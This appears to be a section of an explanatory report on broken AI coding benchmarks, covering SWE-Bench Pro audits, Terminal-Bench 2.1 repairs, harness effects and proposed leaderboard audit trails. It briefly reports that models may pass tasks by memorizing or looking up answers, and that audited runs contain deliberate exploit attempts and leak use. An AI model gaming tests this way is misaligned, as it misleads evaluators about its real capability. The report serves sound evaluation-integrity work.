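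### Retiring a benchmark

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 because many tests rejected correct solutions and models had memorized some of the answers. A stricter harness would have fixed neither problem. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI could no longer tell whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

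Five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* retracted that recommendation. An automatic filter had flagged 286 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then had them reviewed in two ways:

- **Agents with a human decision.** Several agents investigated each task independently. They could run the tests and read the surrounding code, which often resolves an apparent ambiguity. A researcher made the final judgment and classified 200 tasks (27.4%) as broken.
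- **Engineers.** Five software engineers reviewed each task and formed their own view before they read the filter's analysis. They classified 249 tasks (34.1%) as broken.

In one broken task, the description specified a single space at the start of a line but the hidden test required two, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail.

Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. This may be too low, because the reviewers looked only at tasks the filter had flagged.

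The best models had already reached 80.3%, more than the share of sound tasks, so they must have passed some broken ones. Tests that check too little explain part of this, but the agents found that problem in only 4.1% of tasks and the engineers in 9.4%. By either estimate, models also passed some tasks with overly strict tests or incomplete or misleading descriptions. They may have guessed what the tests required, but they could also have remembered it or looked it up.

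Retiring a benchmark prevents new misleading scores but doesn't correct the old ones, and its replacement may have the same faults. The repair by Dan and colleagues shows that a benchmark can remain useful, though for a narrower purpose. The best models solve nearly all of the corrected tasks, so the full set can no longer distinguish between them. It can still distinguish between weaker models, the lowest of which scored 87.2%. On a subset of 51 hard tasks, scores range from 52.9% to 98.0%.

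### Repairs that raise scores

Shortcuts inflate scores, but faulty tasks often lower them. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and released the result as version 2.1 (*Benchmarks as Software*, 2026). In 16 tasks, the instructions didn't match the tests. Twelve broke after release because an outside package or website changed, and eight had environment problems, such as too little memory. Some tasks had more than one fault.

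The repairs changed pass rates substantially on a few tasks. On one that asks for a program that works in both C and Python, the average pass rate rose from 5% to 80% after a change to the tests alone. Pass rates rose on 17 of the 28 tasks and fell on 10, although some of the smaller changes may be noise. The largest fall, from 53.3% to 36.7%, was on a task whose grader had lost the correct answer and was accepting wrong ones.

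When Buchanan and colleagues tested 19 agents on both versions, individual scores changed by up to 12 percentage points, but the ranking barely changed. The rank correlation between the two versions was 0.958, where 1 means an identical order, and no agent moved more than three places. Faulty tasks affect most agents similarly, while a leak helps only the agents that use it. Cursor's strict harness, by comparison, lowered Composer 2.5's score on SWE-Bench Pro by 20.7 points and Opus 4.6's by less than one.

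Time limits can also distort a comparison. More than half of the failed runs on version 2.1 ended because the agent ran out of time. GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's own harness, Codex, than in Terminal-Bench's standard one, Terminus-2. Most of that gap disappeared when the agents had up to 32 times as much time.

The two repair teams disagree about what to do when instructions and tests conflict. Dan and colleagues correct the instructions and never change a hidden test to match them, because a weaker test would measure something different. Buchanan and colleagues more often change the test to accept any correct solution, because describing what the test expects gives the agent part of the answer. Changing the test preserves the task's difficulty but is harder to verify, since someone has to check that the new test doesn't also accept wrong solutions. Dan and colleagues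 can check a new instruction by asking an engineer to solve the task from it.

### An audit trail for every leaderboard

Ganhotra (2026) proposes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every published leaderboard include an audit trail. Each score would come with an account of how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what they did to limit leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If one part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the publisher would report a separate score for that part.

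Ganhotra wants the same standard for companies' internal benchmarks. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, it reported 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)" without disclosing what the benchmark contained or how anyone had checked it. OpenAI also published its conclusion about SWE-Bench Pro without listing the tasks it considered broken. With that list, other developers could have calculated their scores on the sound tasks.

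The trail should cover the runs as well as the benchmark. For example, *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, lists every deliberate exploit attempt found in the audited leaderboard runs, with the score each run received. It also lists 11 borderline cases that it did not count, with their run and step numbers. A reader who disagrees with a decision can change it and recalculate the scores.

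The same kind of data would resolve the main uncertainty in Cursor's figures. The estimate that 74% of the flagged passes would have succeeded anyway is inferred from two overall scores. If Cursor published each task's result in both harnesses, along with the auditor's verdicts, readers could count those passes directly.

The trajectories in an audit trail can reveal a company's prompts and tools, as well as a customer's code if the tasks come from private projects. They may also show the tasks and solutions, which would spoil a benchmark that depends on secrecy. OpenAI recommends protecting published test data with passwords and canary strings, unique pieces of text that help developers keep the data out of training sets. Canary strings work only if developers filter for them. For a private benchmark, it would be better to let an independent auditor read the trajectories and publish only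 the counts, then release the rest when the benchmark is retired.

These objections are weaker for public benchmarks because anyone can already read their tasks and solutions. Dan and colleagues have released the grades for every task and the 5,778 trajectories from their comparison of harnesses.

Labor is the harder problem. Their engineers spent about two hours on each flagged task, and OpenAI assigned five engineers to each of its own. Automation helps but doesn't replace the reviewers. The agents used by Buchanan and colleagues found 20 of the 28 tasks that the final release repaired, but also flagged 15 that it did not repair.

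A small research group may not be able to afford a full review. It can still publish the result of each task, the number of runs, the network settings and any flags, since the harness and the judge already produce most of this. Publishing these would be a reasonable minimum for any public leaderboard, and a full human review would be reasonable for scores that companies use to sell a model or to decide whether it is safe to release.
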